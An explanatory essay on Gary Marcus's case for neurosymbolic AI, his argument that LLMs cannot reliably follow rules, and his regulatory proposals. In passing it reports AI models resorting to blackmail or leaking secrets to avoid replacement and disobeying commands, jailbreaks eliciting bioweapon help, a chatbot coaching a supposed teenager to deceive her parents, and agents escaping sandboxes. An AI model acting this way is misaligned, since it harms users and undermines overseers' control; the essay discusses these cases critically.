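# Gary Marcus on neurosymbolic AI, safety and regulation

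## Gary Marcus and neurosymbolic AI

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a critic of the AI industry. He argues that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot reliably reason soundly or follow rules, and that companies therefore cannot make them safe. He wants developers to move to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he wants governments to oversee what companies release in the meantime. He argued for this oversight before the US Senate in 2023 and in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), a book for general readers.

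Marcus came to AI from psychology. He earned his doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, according to Undark's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI* (2022), and Project Syndicate's *Gary Marcus* lists him as emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University (NYU). He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber acquired in 2016, and later the robotics company Robust.AI. His two main books on AI before 2023 are *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), about neural networks as models of human thought, and *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with Ernest Davis, an NYU computer scientist who works on commonsense reasoning.

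His preference for hybrids predates both books. In the early 1990s he and the psychologist Steven Pinker studied the errors children make with English past tenses. They concluded that children use a rule for regular verbs (add *-ed*) and something like an associative network for irregular ones such as *sing* and *sang*. Marcus and Davis describe this work in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (Communications of the ACM) as an example of two mechanisms handling different parts of one small task.

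Few leading neural-network researchers agreed. AI researchers had been divided since the field's early decades. Some treated thinking as a kind of algebra over symbols, while others hoped to produce it with networks of simple numerical units. After about 2012 the second approach, under the name deep learning, began to prevail. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer, compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once wrongly thought light needed to travel through.

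### How the two kinds of system work

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train the network to compute these probabilities by feeding it billions or trillions of words, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Most models are then trained further to follow instructions.

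In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, Marcus describes this kind of word prediction as autocomplete, useful but unreliable. His example is a system that generated a false claim that Elon Musk had died in a car accident in March 2018. There is plenty of evidence that Musk is alive, but predicting likely words does not involve checking it.

Marcus (2020) gives an earlier example in *The Next Decade in AI*. He gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen. Current models do such sums easily, but Marcus's diagnosis was more general than the error. He concluded that the model had learned that a number belonged in that place but kept no explicit count of frogs that it could update.

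A symbolic program does keep such a count, because it works from a rule that somebody has written down. One of Marcus's examples is a line that computes a bill:

total_cost = item_cost × number_ordered

In a program that multiplies price by quantity, the names "price" and "quantity" are variables. If a customer orders 12 widgets at $3 each, the program binds 12 and 3 to the variables, multiplies them and returns 36. Bugs aside, it would handle an order for 7,041 widgets the same way, even if nobody had ever placed one, because the programmer defined the operation for all numbers without using examples. This is what Marcus means by symbol manipulation.

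Symbol manipulation is weak at learning. Variables and operations alone do not provide a way to find the right rule in a mass of data, so people have to supply it. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense in logical form, took thousands of person-years. Marcus, who admired Lenat and later wrote a paper with him, concedes that most researchers who know of Cyc regard it as a failure.

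### The identity-function example

Marcus has long used one small experiment, first published in 1998, to show what he thinks neural networks lack. The task is to copy a binary number, so the correct rule is f(x) = x. Every number in the training set ends in 0. The rows below follow the version in *The Next Decade in AI*.

| Input | Relation to the training set | Rule "output = input" | Typical network output |
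|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | included in it | 1010 | 1010 |
| 1100 | new, ends in 0 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 0011 | new, ends in 1 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | new, ends in 1 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copies new numbers correctly as long as they end in 0. When they end in 1, it gets the last digit wrong.

The reason lies in the training method, as Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, explains. The network has one input node and one output node for each digit, with a layer of hidden nodes in between. It learns by backpropagation, which changes the weight on each connection by an amount

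Δw = η × δ × a

where a is the activation of the node that the connection comes from, δ is the error signal at the node it leads to, and η is a fixed step size. The last input digit is 0 in every training example. So a is always 0 for that node, Δw is 0 too, and the connections leading out of it never change. At the other end of the network, backpropagation adjusts the weights into each output node using only that node's own error. The last output node has never had any target but 0, and it learns to produce 0 whatever the input. The other three digits have learned to copy, but nothing carries this over to the fourth. All the output nodes do influence the shared hidden layer, which Marcus found was not enough to help.

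Marcus used a second network to test whether the failure was due simply to a lack of training examples in which the last digit of the output was 1. This network had two jobs, copying a number or inverting it (so that 1110 becomes 0001), with an extra input node to select the job. He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit numbers, which gave it plenty of examples of outputs ending in 1, but to copy only the numbers ending in 0. It still could not copy 1111.

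Marcus acknowledges that the network's answer, 1110, is not a mathematical mistake. It fits the training examples as well as 1111 does, and the probability of a final 1 in those examples is exactly zero. He objects that people shown the same examples guess 1111, so a network of this kind is a poor model of how people generalize.

He also had evidence from infants. In a 1999 study, he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as *ga na ga* and *li ti li*, then tested them on entirely new syllables. The infants looked longer towards the sound when a sentence broke the pattern (*wo fe fe*) than when it kept it (*wo fe wo*), which suggests they had learned the abstract pattern as well as the particular sounds. Marcus does not think people always generalize this freely. He cites a study in which people learned to correct their aim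 with a computer mouse at one or two spots on a screen, and the correction faded with distance from those spots.

The result applies to multilayer perceptrons that spread each variable over several nodes and learn by backpropagation. If a network instead represents a whole number with a single node, its output can be just w × input. Training then only has to find w, and once w reaches 1 the network copies every number. Marcus holds that such a network implements a rule rather than doing without one. Input encoding matters in later work too. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) includes a proof that a broad class of learners, including neural networks, cannot extend identity beyond the training set under certain encodings. In its experiments, networks failed when each item had its own input node and partly succeeded with a distributed encoding.

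The example is now out of date as a test of AI. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus describes the networks in the book as three-layer forerunners of today's deeper ones. LLMs have a different architecture, the transformer, which can carry information from one position in a text to another, and they will copy 1111 on request. Marcus draws a broader claim from the experiment, which he repeated to Leah Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that neural networks are good at interpolating between the cases they have seen and poor at extrapolating beyond them. The perceptron result cannot establish that claim for LLMs, so it has to be tested on LLMs directly.

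### Ways of combining networks and symbols

Neurosymbolic AI is a family of designs. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call it a "broad church" and list many branches. Three basic arrangements cover most of what matters here, and they differ in how much the symbolic part can guarantee.

In one arrangement, a neural network proposes answers and a symbolic program checks them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are the best-known examples. In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a deduction engine. The engine works out what follows from the facts of the problem. When it gets stuck, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine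 tries again. In AlphaProof, a language model guides a search through possible proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so the language model can make many mistakes without a false proof being accepted.

Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, welcomed the result as proof that the two approaches work together, and noted that DeepMind had described AlphaGeometry as neuro-symbolic. He also noted that human experts had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, which he called a kind of cheat. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but it cannot guarantee that the statement means the same as the original question in English.

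A second approach is to let the network call symbolic tools. A chatbot asked for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo can query the Wolfram Alpha knowledge engine instead of predicting a plausible figure. Other systems have an LLM turn a puzzle into logical formulas for a logic program to solve, or have it write code and run it. The tool's calculation is dependable, but the LLM may misread the question and send the wrong request, or fail to call the tool when it should.

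Designers can also build rules into the network or its training. One method translates known rules into the network's structure and starting weights. Another adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty for breaking the rule

where λ sets how heavily the rule counts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that logic and this kind of learning do not mix. A logical rule is either kept or broken, while gradient-based training needs quantities that change smoothly. The usual answer is to replace true and false with probabilities or degrees of truth, which do change smoothly. The price is that the rule becomes a pressure on the network and stops being a strict limit. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network may still break the rule after training.

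The field is so broad that it is not always clear what would count as evidence for or against Marcus. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) holds that an LLM is not neurosymbolic just because its inputs and outputs are symbols or because its developers wrote it in Python. He does count an agent that writes and runs code, once symbol manipulation is part of the system. Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a dedicated logic solver. If it does, many commercial chatbots are already neurosymbolic, and their successes support Marcus's case for hybrids but weaken the impression that industry has ignored his advice.

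In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus says that if a pure neural network worked well and its parts turned out to correspond to variables and operations on them, he would count that as a victory for symbol manipulation as well as for neural networks. He would count a successful network with no such parts as a defeat for symbol manipulation. Telling the two cases apart requires working out how the network functions, which is hard to do with a large model.

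### What "trustworthy" means

Marcus considers hybrids necessary for trustworthy AI but not sufficient. *The Next Decade in AI* sets out three further requirements: a large store of knowledge, much of it about causes; ways of reasoning with that knowledge; and internal models of the current situation, which the system updates as things change. The goal is what he calls robust AI, which can reliably apply what it knows to a wide range of problems and carry what it learns from one setting to another, about as well as an ordinary adult. He contrasts this with "pointillistic" intelligence, which succeeds in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. One of his examples is an image classifier that recognizes school buses but not one lying on its side on a snowy road.

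The same essay says that we should not trust an AI system that we cannot count on to behave reliably. A footnote adds that reliability alone is not enough, because trust also depends on values and good engineering practice.

In the extract from *Rebooting AI* printed with The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, Marcus and Davis ask AI developers to adopt habits that other engineers take for granted. If engineers expect an elevator to carry half a ton, they make sure it can carry five tons. The space shuttle had five identical computers so that it could still fly if some of them failed. Marcus and Davis also want stress tests, fail-safes and designs that are easy to maintain, and they want laws and industry standards to require good practice. They accept that the standard should depend on the use. Software that is right 90% of the time is good enough for tagging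 friends in personal photos, but not for police looking for suspects.

In the interview that follows the extract, Marcus says the field has no sound way to validate machine learning. Developers try a system in a range of circumstances and hope it will also work in unusual ones. He says that, in the long run, society will have to require some built-in values. A household robot would need to recognize the value of human life before it left the factory, and he does not want that to depend on what happened to be in its training data.

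## The argument that AI must follow rules reliably to be safe

Marcus makes parts of this argument in a book, several essays and written answers to US senators. The combined argument has four premises.

1. A safe system must respect its limits even in situations that its training did not cover. In the interview that The Economist printed with its extract from *Rebooting AI*, Marcus describes a driverless car that copes with highways but makes bad decisions on a crowded city street in a snowstorm. Researchers call this kind of change distribution shift. In his 2022 essay for the magazine Noema, Marcus calls it the "Achilles' heel" of current neural networks.

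2. An LLM can state a rule and still break it. Marcus (2025), in *LLMs*, points out that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, instructs Claude not to help anyone build biological weapons, yet users have talked it into helping. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The models often disobeyed direct commands.

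3. More training and better filters make breaches rarer but do not end them. In the same essay Marcus says that developers keep writing richer prompts that are "never followed to the letter". Two years earlier, Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, told senators that he saw no immediate way to guarantee that chatbots were safe for teenagers. One chatbot, talking to a tester who posed as a girl of thirteen, had explained how she could deceive her parents about going away with a man of 31.

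4. People can inspect explicit rules, and a program can enforce them. The Noema essay presents symbols as a route to AI that is "safe, trustworthy and interpretable". In 2025 Marcus put his hopes in alternatives to LLMs that would be more transparent and easier to instruct.

He concludes that safe AI needs a hybrid. A purely symbolic system would have the rules but would learn too poorly to be useful.

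The evidence for the second and third premises is good, but Marcus also makes two weaker claims. He infers from the jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) that Claude does not understand its instructions. But people also break rules they understand, so disobedience alone does not show a lack of understanding. He also wrote in 2025 that obedience was not improving, although he granted in a footnote to the same essay that newer reasoning models would probably do much better in one of his examples. His argument works without either claim, as long as some breaches remain.

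### What "do no harm" requires

A spending limit is an easy rule to write and enforce, but Marcus and Davis make a more ambitious proposal in *Rebooting AI*. They argue that if a machine understood time, space and causality, researchers could program it to obey general instructions, such as not injuring a human being. This instruction is close to the novelist Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm by doing nothing. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), they explain why they think statistics are not enough: "If all you can calculate is statistical correlation, you can't conceptualize harm."

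A robot can follow an instruction not to injure anyone only if it can work out what might cause an injury. A household robot carrying a pan of boiling water past a toddler has to track where the child is, anticipate where the child may be in two seconds, and predict that a spill would burn. If it puts the pan on the edge of the stove and leaves, it has to foresee what the child might do next.

Part of this argument is out of date. In 2019 Marcus and Davis complained that none of Google's first ten results answered the question "Did George Washington own a computer?" Today's chatbots answer it easily, and they can explain why boiling water is dangerous near a toddler. It is now harder to get a system to act on such knowledge every time.

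In written answers to senators in June 2023, Marcus said that generative AI systems are "not a good substrate" for reasoning about human values. He gave this as his expert opinion, with little argument beyond the complaint that current systems repeat statistics without much comprehension. He wanted the government to fund AI that could reason about human values, but thought such AI was a long way off.

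The designer of a symbolic system would have to give it a correct definition of harm and also make it reject every plan that it predicts will hurt someone. The definition alone would not solve the problem, just as an LLM does not solve it by reciting one. A symbolic system can be built to reject such plans, which is a real advantage, but it could still accept a harmful plan if it failed to predict the harm.

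### How rare breaches add up

Even a very obedient system can be dangerous if it acts often enough. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement, and they assume that errors are independent of one another. If an agent has a chance p of breaking a rule each time it acts, its chance of at least one breach in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an AI system has an independent 0.1% chance of breaching a rule on each action, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 actions is about 63%. A checker that examines each action before it takes effect and blocks 99% of breaches would reduce the chance per action to 0.001% and the chance over 1,000 actions to about 1%. Over 100,000 actions, however, the chance would again be about 63%.

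Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all the breaches happen in 1% of jobs, and the agent breaks the rule in 10% of its actions on those jobs. The average is still 0.1% per action, but a job of 1,000 actions now has only about a 1% chance of any breach, and a job that has breaches will have about 100 of them. A checker's errors can also be related, so that it consistently misses certain kinds of breach, and an agent that keeps trying different routes to its goal may find one that the checker misses.

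For some rules, a checker can do far better than 99%. If the rule is "never delete this file", the operating system can refuse any command that would remove the file, whatever the LLM proposes. The designer also has to account for an agent overwriting the file or wiping the whole disk, but a computer can recognize those operations too.

"Do no harm" does not translate into a list of forbidden operations, because the same email can be harmless to one person and devastating to another. To apply the rule, the checker would have to predict an action's consequences and judge whether they were harmful. In practice this would probably take another learned model, which could make the same sort of mistakes the checker was meant to catch. Marcus recognized this difficulty in *Moral Machines*, a 2012 essay for The New Yorker, where he observed that an automated car that aimed to minimize harm "would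 never leave the driveway".

### Determinism and narrow tools

Marcus (2026) argues in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that developers must either find a way to make LLMs more reliable or start over and "make determinism the central mission". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input.

A system can give the same output every time and still be wrong. Once trained, the network in Marcus's identity-function experiment is deterministic, and it always makes the mistake of outputting 1110 when the input is 1111. Developers can make an LLM nearly deterministic by having the software always pick the most likely token, but that does not make the model follow rules more reliably. It may break a rule in the same way whenever it gets the same prompt.

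Marcus could reply that he is asking for more than repetition, since the same passage calls for AI that follows instructions "reliably and consistently". Determinism helps with that. Engineers can reproduce a deterministic failure, trace its cause and check that they have fixed it, while a fault that shows up once in a thousand runs can easily get through testing. This is a good reason to want determinism in the part of a system that enforces limits, but a weaker reason to want it everywhere.

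His examples of safe AI raise a different problem. He names search engines, recommendation engines and route planners, and says that none of them has ever unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox (a closed test environment), as LLM agents did in 2026. But a route planner only produces a route, so it can't hack anything, however badly it works. The Washington question shows that a search engine can also be unreliable and still do little damage. His examples aren't all purely classical AI either, because the big search and recommendation services have used neural networks for years.

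The best defense of Marcus is that he has long treated narrowness as a safeguard. In their 2019 article, he and Davis wrote that society could either change its approach to AI or keep the current one and greatly restrict what the machines may do. In his 2026 essay, he likewise argues that developers should stop giving untrustworthy AI access to the internet. This position is consistent, but it means that the safety record of route planners is evidence for restricting AI systems and gives little evidence about whether a general-purpose agent with symbolic parts would be safe.

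### Values and guarantees

Some critics who favor hybrid systems still doubt that anyone can write human values down. *On Gary Marcus*, a personal blog post on Neon Vagabond, supports neurosymbolic AI as an interim approach but argues that common sense involves too many assumptions and exceptions for people to encode. On this view, a symbolic system would also be brittle, though in a different way. The long struggle to build Cyc gives this objection some support.

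In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, a 2019 interview, Davis responded to a critic who had asked him how programmers could settle ethics when philosophers had failed to do so in 2,000 years. Davis said that they did not have to, because a machine needs to understand ethics only well enough to avoid "spectacularly foolish and evil things", which he thought was achievable. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, he and Marcus propose building in some basic knowledge and letting the machine learn the rest by observing the world, rather than having people write everything by hand.

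This makes the requirement much easier to meet, and it seems right that a robot can avoid mass murder without a finished moral theory. But in some cases the machine would still have to recognize that something terrible is about to happen. Much of that recognition would depend on the learned part of the system, where Marcus expects errors.

The premises also do not fully support the conclusion. If breaches never quite end, nobody can guarantee that an LLM is safe, but it may still be possible to make one safe enough. Marcus and Davis accept less than perfection in *Rebooting AI*. They suggest that if a driverless car needs a pedestrian detector that is 99.9999% accurate, engineers should aim for 99.99999%, which still leaves one miss in ten million.

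They reply that nobody can yet validate machine learning the way an aircraft manufacturer validates a part. They compare the situation to a company saying its car engine works 95% of the time without mentioning the temperatures at which it is safe to run. A low error rate in ordinary tests is weak evidence of how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, and even weaker evidence of how it will behave when an attacker is looking for a single prompt that makes it fail.

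This reply convincingly supports the claim that developers have not shown their LLMs to be safe, which is a good reason for caution with agents that can do serious damage. But it does not show that adding symbols is the only way to make AI reliable. Marcus himself allows for another way when he says that developers could make LLMs more reliable.

### Evidence from a puzzle

One of the most disputed tests of rule-following is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple found that LLMs solved versions with a few disks but failed completely with more. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, takes this as evidence that LLMs are no substitute for a conventional algorithm. He says the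 most popular rebuttal turned out to be an AI-generated joke full of errors, and he found the serious replies weak.

Small errors that add up over many moves could explain at least part of the result. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish a ten-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time, even if it used the right method throughout. If allowed to write code, the model could also solve the puzzle with a short program.

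A 2026 study by Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University is harder to explain this way. They tested vision-language-action models, relatives of LLMs that control robots, against a hybrid in which a neural network recognized patterns and a symbolic planner chose the moves. Marcus reports these success rates:

| System | Three blocks | Four blocks (new to the system) |
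|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 95% | 78% |
| Best vision-language-action model | 34% | 0% |

The four-block version needs only 15 moves, against seven for three blocks. If independent errors were the only cause of failure, the 34% would fall to about 10% and the 95% to about 90%. Both systems did worse than that, so the new version seems to have caused each of them extra trouble. The hybrid did much better and used far less energy.

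This is evidence that a symbolic planner can help a system generalize. But the researchers built their hybrid for this kind of task, as Marcus acknowledges, and he wants a general-purpose system that can work out what each new situation requires. The hybrid also failed more than a fifth of the time on the larger puzzle, which would be a poor record for a safety system.

### The machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

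Mathematics provides stronger evidence that symbols can make the output of an LLM trustworthy. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had produced a complete proof that a computer could check until August 2026, when dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they wrote 13 million lines in the formal language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

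The LLM had symbolic help throughout. The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that arranges mathematical statements in a tree, links them with Lean proofs and tracks which theorems depend on which others, and Lean checked the result. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, says the platform made the proof possible.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. Nobody has to trust the agents or read their 13 million lines. Even a badly chosen definition in the middle would not matter, provided the final statement really is Fermat's and Lean accepts every step leading to it. The guarantee depends on Lean working properly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made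 a bogus proof look valid.

This arrangement, like AlphaProof's, does what it should according to Marcus's fourth premise. It also shows that the part proposing the steps does not need to be deterministic.

Similar guarantees are possible outside pure mathematics. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains that engineers have used tools like Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. This work used to be slow even for experts, but people can now have AI write the Lean code, as the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes. LLMs are therefore making formal verification easier, which fits Marcus's preference for hybrids but is in tension with his suggestion of going back to square one.

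The guarantee covers only the theorem, not how Claude will behave when it is handling somebody's email. Lean can reject a million bad steps without anyone coming to harm, but a checker for an agent has to stop a bad action before it happens. It also needs an exact definition of a bad action, and nobody has an exact definition of harm like the one mathematicians already had for a valid proof.

### The dispute over LLMs that use tools

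In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus counts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as neurosymbolic too. He says its core includes a large IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In a World Science Festival conversation, he said the same of the "harness", the conventional software that developers put around an LLM.

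Some readers think Marcus is changing his position after the fact. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News accused him of calling LLMs the wrong approach for years, then retreating to the much weaker claim that LLMs with code interpreters are neurosymbolic. Another commenter replied with a passage from Marcus's 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, in which he wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many".

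Marcus has the stronger case on consistency, because he had already written in a 2022 Noema essay that any system using both symbols and neural networks was a hybrid. But that definition is too broad. Every chatbot runs on conventional code, so a few more conditionals cannot separate a safe system from an unsafe one. Counting branch points also doesn't show why Claude Code works well. That would require testing the same harness with weaker and stronger models, and the same model with and without the harness.

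Marcus finds Claude Code impressive but says that it still makes plenty of mistakes and "still can't be trusted". This is consistent with his view that hybrids are necessary but not sufficient. But if a neurosymbolic system can be as untrustworthy as he says Claude Code is, we can predict very little about a system's safety from the label "neurosymbolic" alone.

A narrower version of the thesis would be easier to test if it required the symbolic part to have final control over what the system does, as Lean had over the Fermat proof, instead of being a tool that the LLM may use or ignore. Researchers could give an agent unfamiliar tasks and a fixed set of written limits, then count the breaches with and without a checker that can block its actions. Marcus's fourth premise would be in doubt if the checker made little difference, and his conclusion would be in doubt if the agent did just as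 well without it.

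## What Marcus asks governments to do

Marcus argued for government oversight before a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also testified. All three wanted some regulation, but they disagreed about what should trigger it.

### The Senate hearing

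Marcus told the senators that they faced a "perfect storm" of irresponsible companies, widespread deployment, too little regulation and inherently unreliable systems. Only the last is a claim about the technology. Governments can act on the other three without deciding whether anyone can make LLMs reliable, so someone who rejects Marcus's view of neural networks could still accept much of his program.

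Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before companies released them widely, in something like a clinical trial. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he summed up the big companies' preferred plan as "Trust us" and asked why anyone should. He thought the world might eventually need a neutral international body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety.

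Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses which reforms they would make. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide deployment, an agency to monitor products afterwards, and funding for research into AI that can reason about what it is doing.

Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under her plan, the strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, companies would have to assess those uses for bias and other harms, and people would always know when they were dealing with a machine.

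Montgomery's approach makes sense for many products. The same LLM may draft wedding speeches and screen job applicants, and only the applicants need much legal protection from its mistakes. The approach works less well when nobody knows the uses in advance. Marcus told the senators that within weeks of GPT-4's release, outside developers had built Auto-GPT, which could write code and had direct access to the internet. A list of risky uses drawn up before then could easily have missed it, and so could a review of GPT-4 before its release. This is a good reason to keep checking systems after they go on sale.

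Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards for AI, like the nutrition labels on food. Altman and Marcus both liked the idea, but Marcus pointed out that if the test questions were in a model's training data, a high score may only show that the model memorized the answers. Outside testers therefore need to know what a company trained its model on.

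### The written answers of June 2023

Marcus gave more detail in his written replies to the senators a month later. Before a large release, a company would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would evaluate it and could ask for more data or further safeguards. After release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation. A small research deployment might only need to register.

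A simple calculation shows why he needs both the review and the audits. Suppose testers want to be 95% sure that a chatbot fails dangerously in no more than a fraction p of conversations. If they see no failures at all, and their tests resemble real use, they need about

n = 3 / p

conversations. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, they would need about three million. A chatbot that just met this standard and held 100 million conversations a day could still fail 100 times a day. Drug regulators have the same problem with rare side effects, so they go on monitoring medicines after approving them.

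Marcus emphasizes large deployments, but an agent that breaks out of a sandbox during a company's own tests can do damage before there is a release to review. Altman's proposal covered development as well as release, so it could apply to such tests.

Marcus modeled the approval system on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States. A new national agency would look out for risks and opportunities, coordinate existing agencies and find gaps in the law. It might have separate directors for generative AI and driverless cars, or for risks such as cybercrime and market manipulation. He also wanted a global agency to coordinate policy between countries.

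He also asked for new liability rules that would hold companies responsible for harm they cause indirectly, for example when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of bots. Licensing, along with watermarks that identify which system produced an output, would help investigators trace the harm. These measures would be hard to enforce for models that anyone can download, because users can often remove the watermarks and no agency can recall every copy.

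His copyright proposals were stricter. Companies would need the owner's opt-in consent and a paid license to train on a copyrighted work. After perhaps three years, "pure black box systems" that could not identify and pay the creators behind a given output would lose legal access to copyrighted material. If Congress had adopted this rule at once, the deadline would have fallen in mid-2026. The requirement would have been very hard for an LLM to meet, because training blends the influence of a vast number of documents into the same weights. A chatbot can cite a web page it has just looked up, but that does not identify the training texts that shaped its answer.

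An obvious objection to FDA-style approval is that it would make people wait longer for useful products. In his testimony, Altman cited Be My Eyes, an app that used GPT-4 to help people with impaired vision find their way around. If a review had delayed GPT-4 by a year, those users would have waited a year longer for that help. Companies also change their models often, and the agency would have to decide which changes needed a new review. Marcus partly answers the objection by asking regulators to weigh risks against benefits. Under that standard, a chatbot that makes mistakes could still win approval if it did enough good.

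Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Altman proposed licenses that his own company could afford more easily than a start-up could. Marcus warned in 2023 that heavy requirements might keep small companies out while doing little for safety. His lighter rules for small deployments would help, and independent scientists would give the agency advice from outside the industry. But he also wanted companies to pay for copyright inspections, which would burden small ones most unless the fees rose with company size.

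### *Taming Silicon Valley*

By September 2024, when Marcus published *Taming Silicon Valley*, he was appealing to the public as well as to legislators. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes his complaint that AI companies want citizens to absorb the harm their products do "without them paying a nickel". His examples include misinformation that damages democracy and kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices.

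In the book, Marcus again calls for transparency, liability, independent oversight, a national agency and international governance. He also asks for stronger privacy and data rights, public education about AI, incentives for companies to build better systems, and research into trustworthy AI.

In a passage that Hoffmann quotes, Marcus writes that AI is not on the best path "either technically or morally". The technical and moral complaints need different remedies. When a kidnapper clones a child's voice to frighten the parents, the software has done what its user asked. More reliable software would not help the parents and might make the fraud more convincing. Liability rules could help, because they give the software's developer a reason to make it harder to abuse.

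### The boycott and the pause

Within two years of the hearing, Altman had dropped his calls for caution, AFP reported. By September 2026 Marcus had given up on the federal government. In his essay calling for a boycott of generative AI, he wrote that the senators had seemed to want to act in 2023 but "nothing substantial has been put to a vote". He called the White House's policy opaque and its officials technically naive, and thought they were too close to OpenAI to take serious action. These complaints also count against his plan for a national agency, since an administration too close to the companies could appoint people who are equally close to them.

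Marcus described the boycott as a last resort. He preferred a pause in building, or at least deploying, what he calls "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He would lift the pause if the leading companies got their "house in order", and he does not want a permanent ban, even on superintelligence. He fears catastrophes such as engineered epidemics, though he doubts that AI will wipe out humanity.

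Marcus uses "incorrigible" in an unusual sense. AI safety researchers generally call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. By that definition, a chatbot that always accepted shutdown would be corrigible even if it often gave dangerous medical advice, but it would be incorrigible in Marcus's sense.

The pause goes much further than his 2023 proposals. An FDA-like agency would let companies release a flawed system if its benefits outweighed its risks, whereas Marcus now wants to wait "until reliability and trustworthiness can be ensured". His definition of incorrigible AI leaves open who would decide that a system had become trustworthy and on what evidence. The safety cases he proposed in 2023 could help settle both questions. Regulators could set a standard for each kind of use and let a company resume once outside experts agreed it had met the standard.

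A pause on building would also stop useful work in which nobody has to trust the LLM, such as the machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But a pause on deployment could exempt systems that have a dependable checker and cannot act on the outside world.

### Competition with China

The most common objection to a pause is that China would carry on. Marcus expected this and answered that the United States should make a deal with China. In his September essay he quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who says that companies that build something dangerous because China will build it anyway had better be really sure that China will.

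His plan for the deal resembles his old idea of a CERN for AI but has a different purpose. In 2023 he told the Senate that the institution should work on safety. In a July 2026 post, he argued for an international project that would apply AI to medicine and science and share the results with the world, an idea he said he had first proposed in 2016. *美AI学者喊话特朗普* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes the post. Two months later, in *President Trump’s Date With Destiny?* (2026), Marcus urged Trump to raise the matter with Xi Jinping in a conversation planned for September 24. Marcus said his strategy focused on cooperation on "AI for good" and not on deals over chips.

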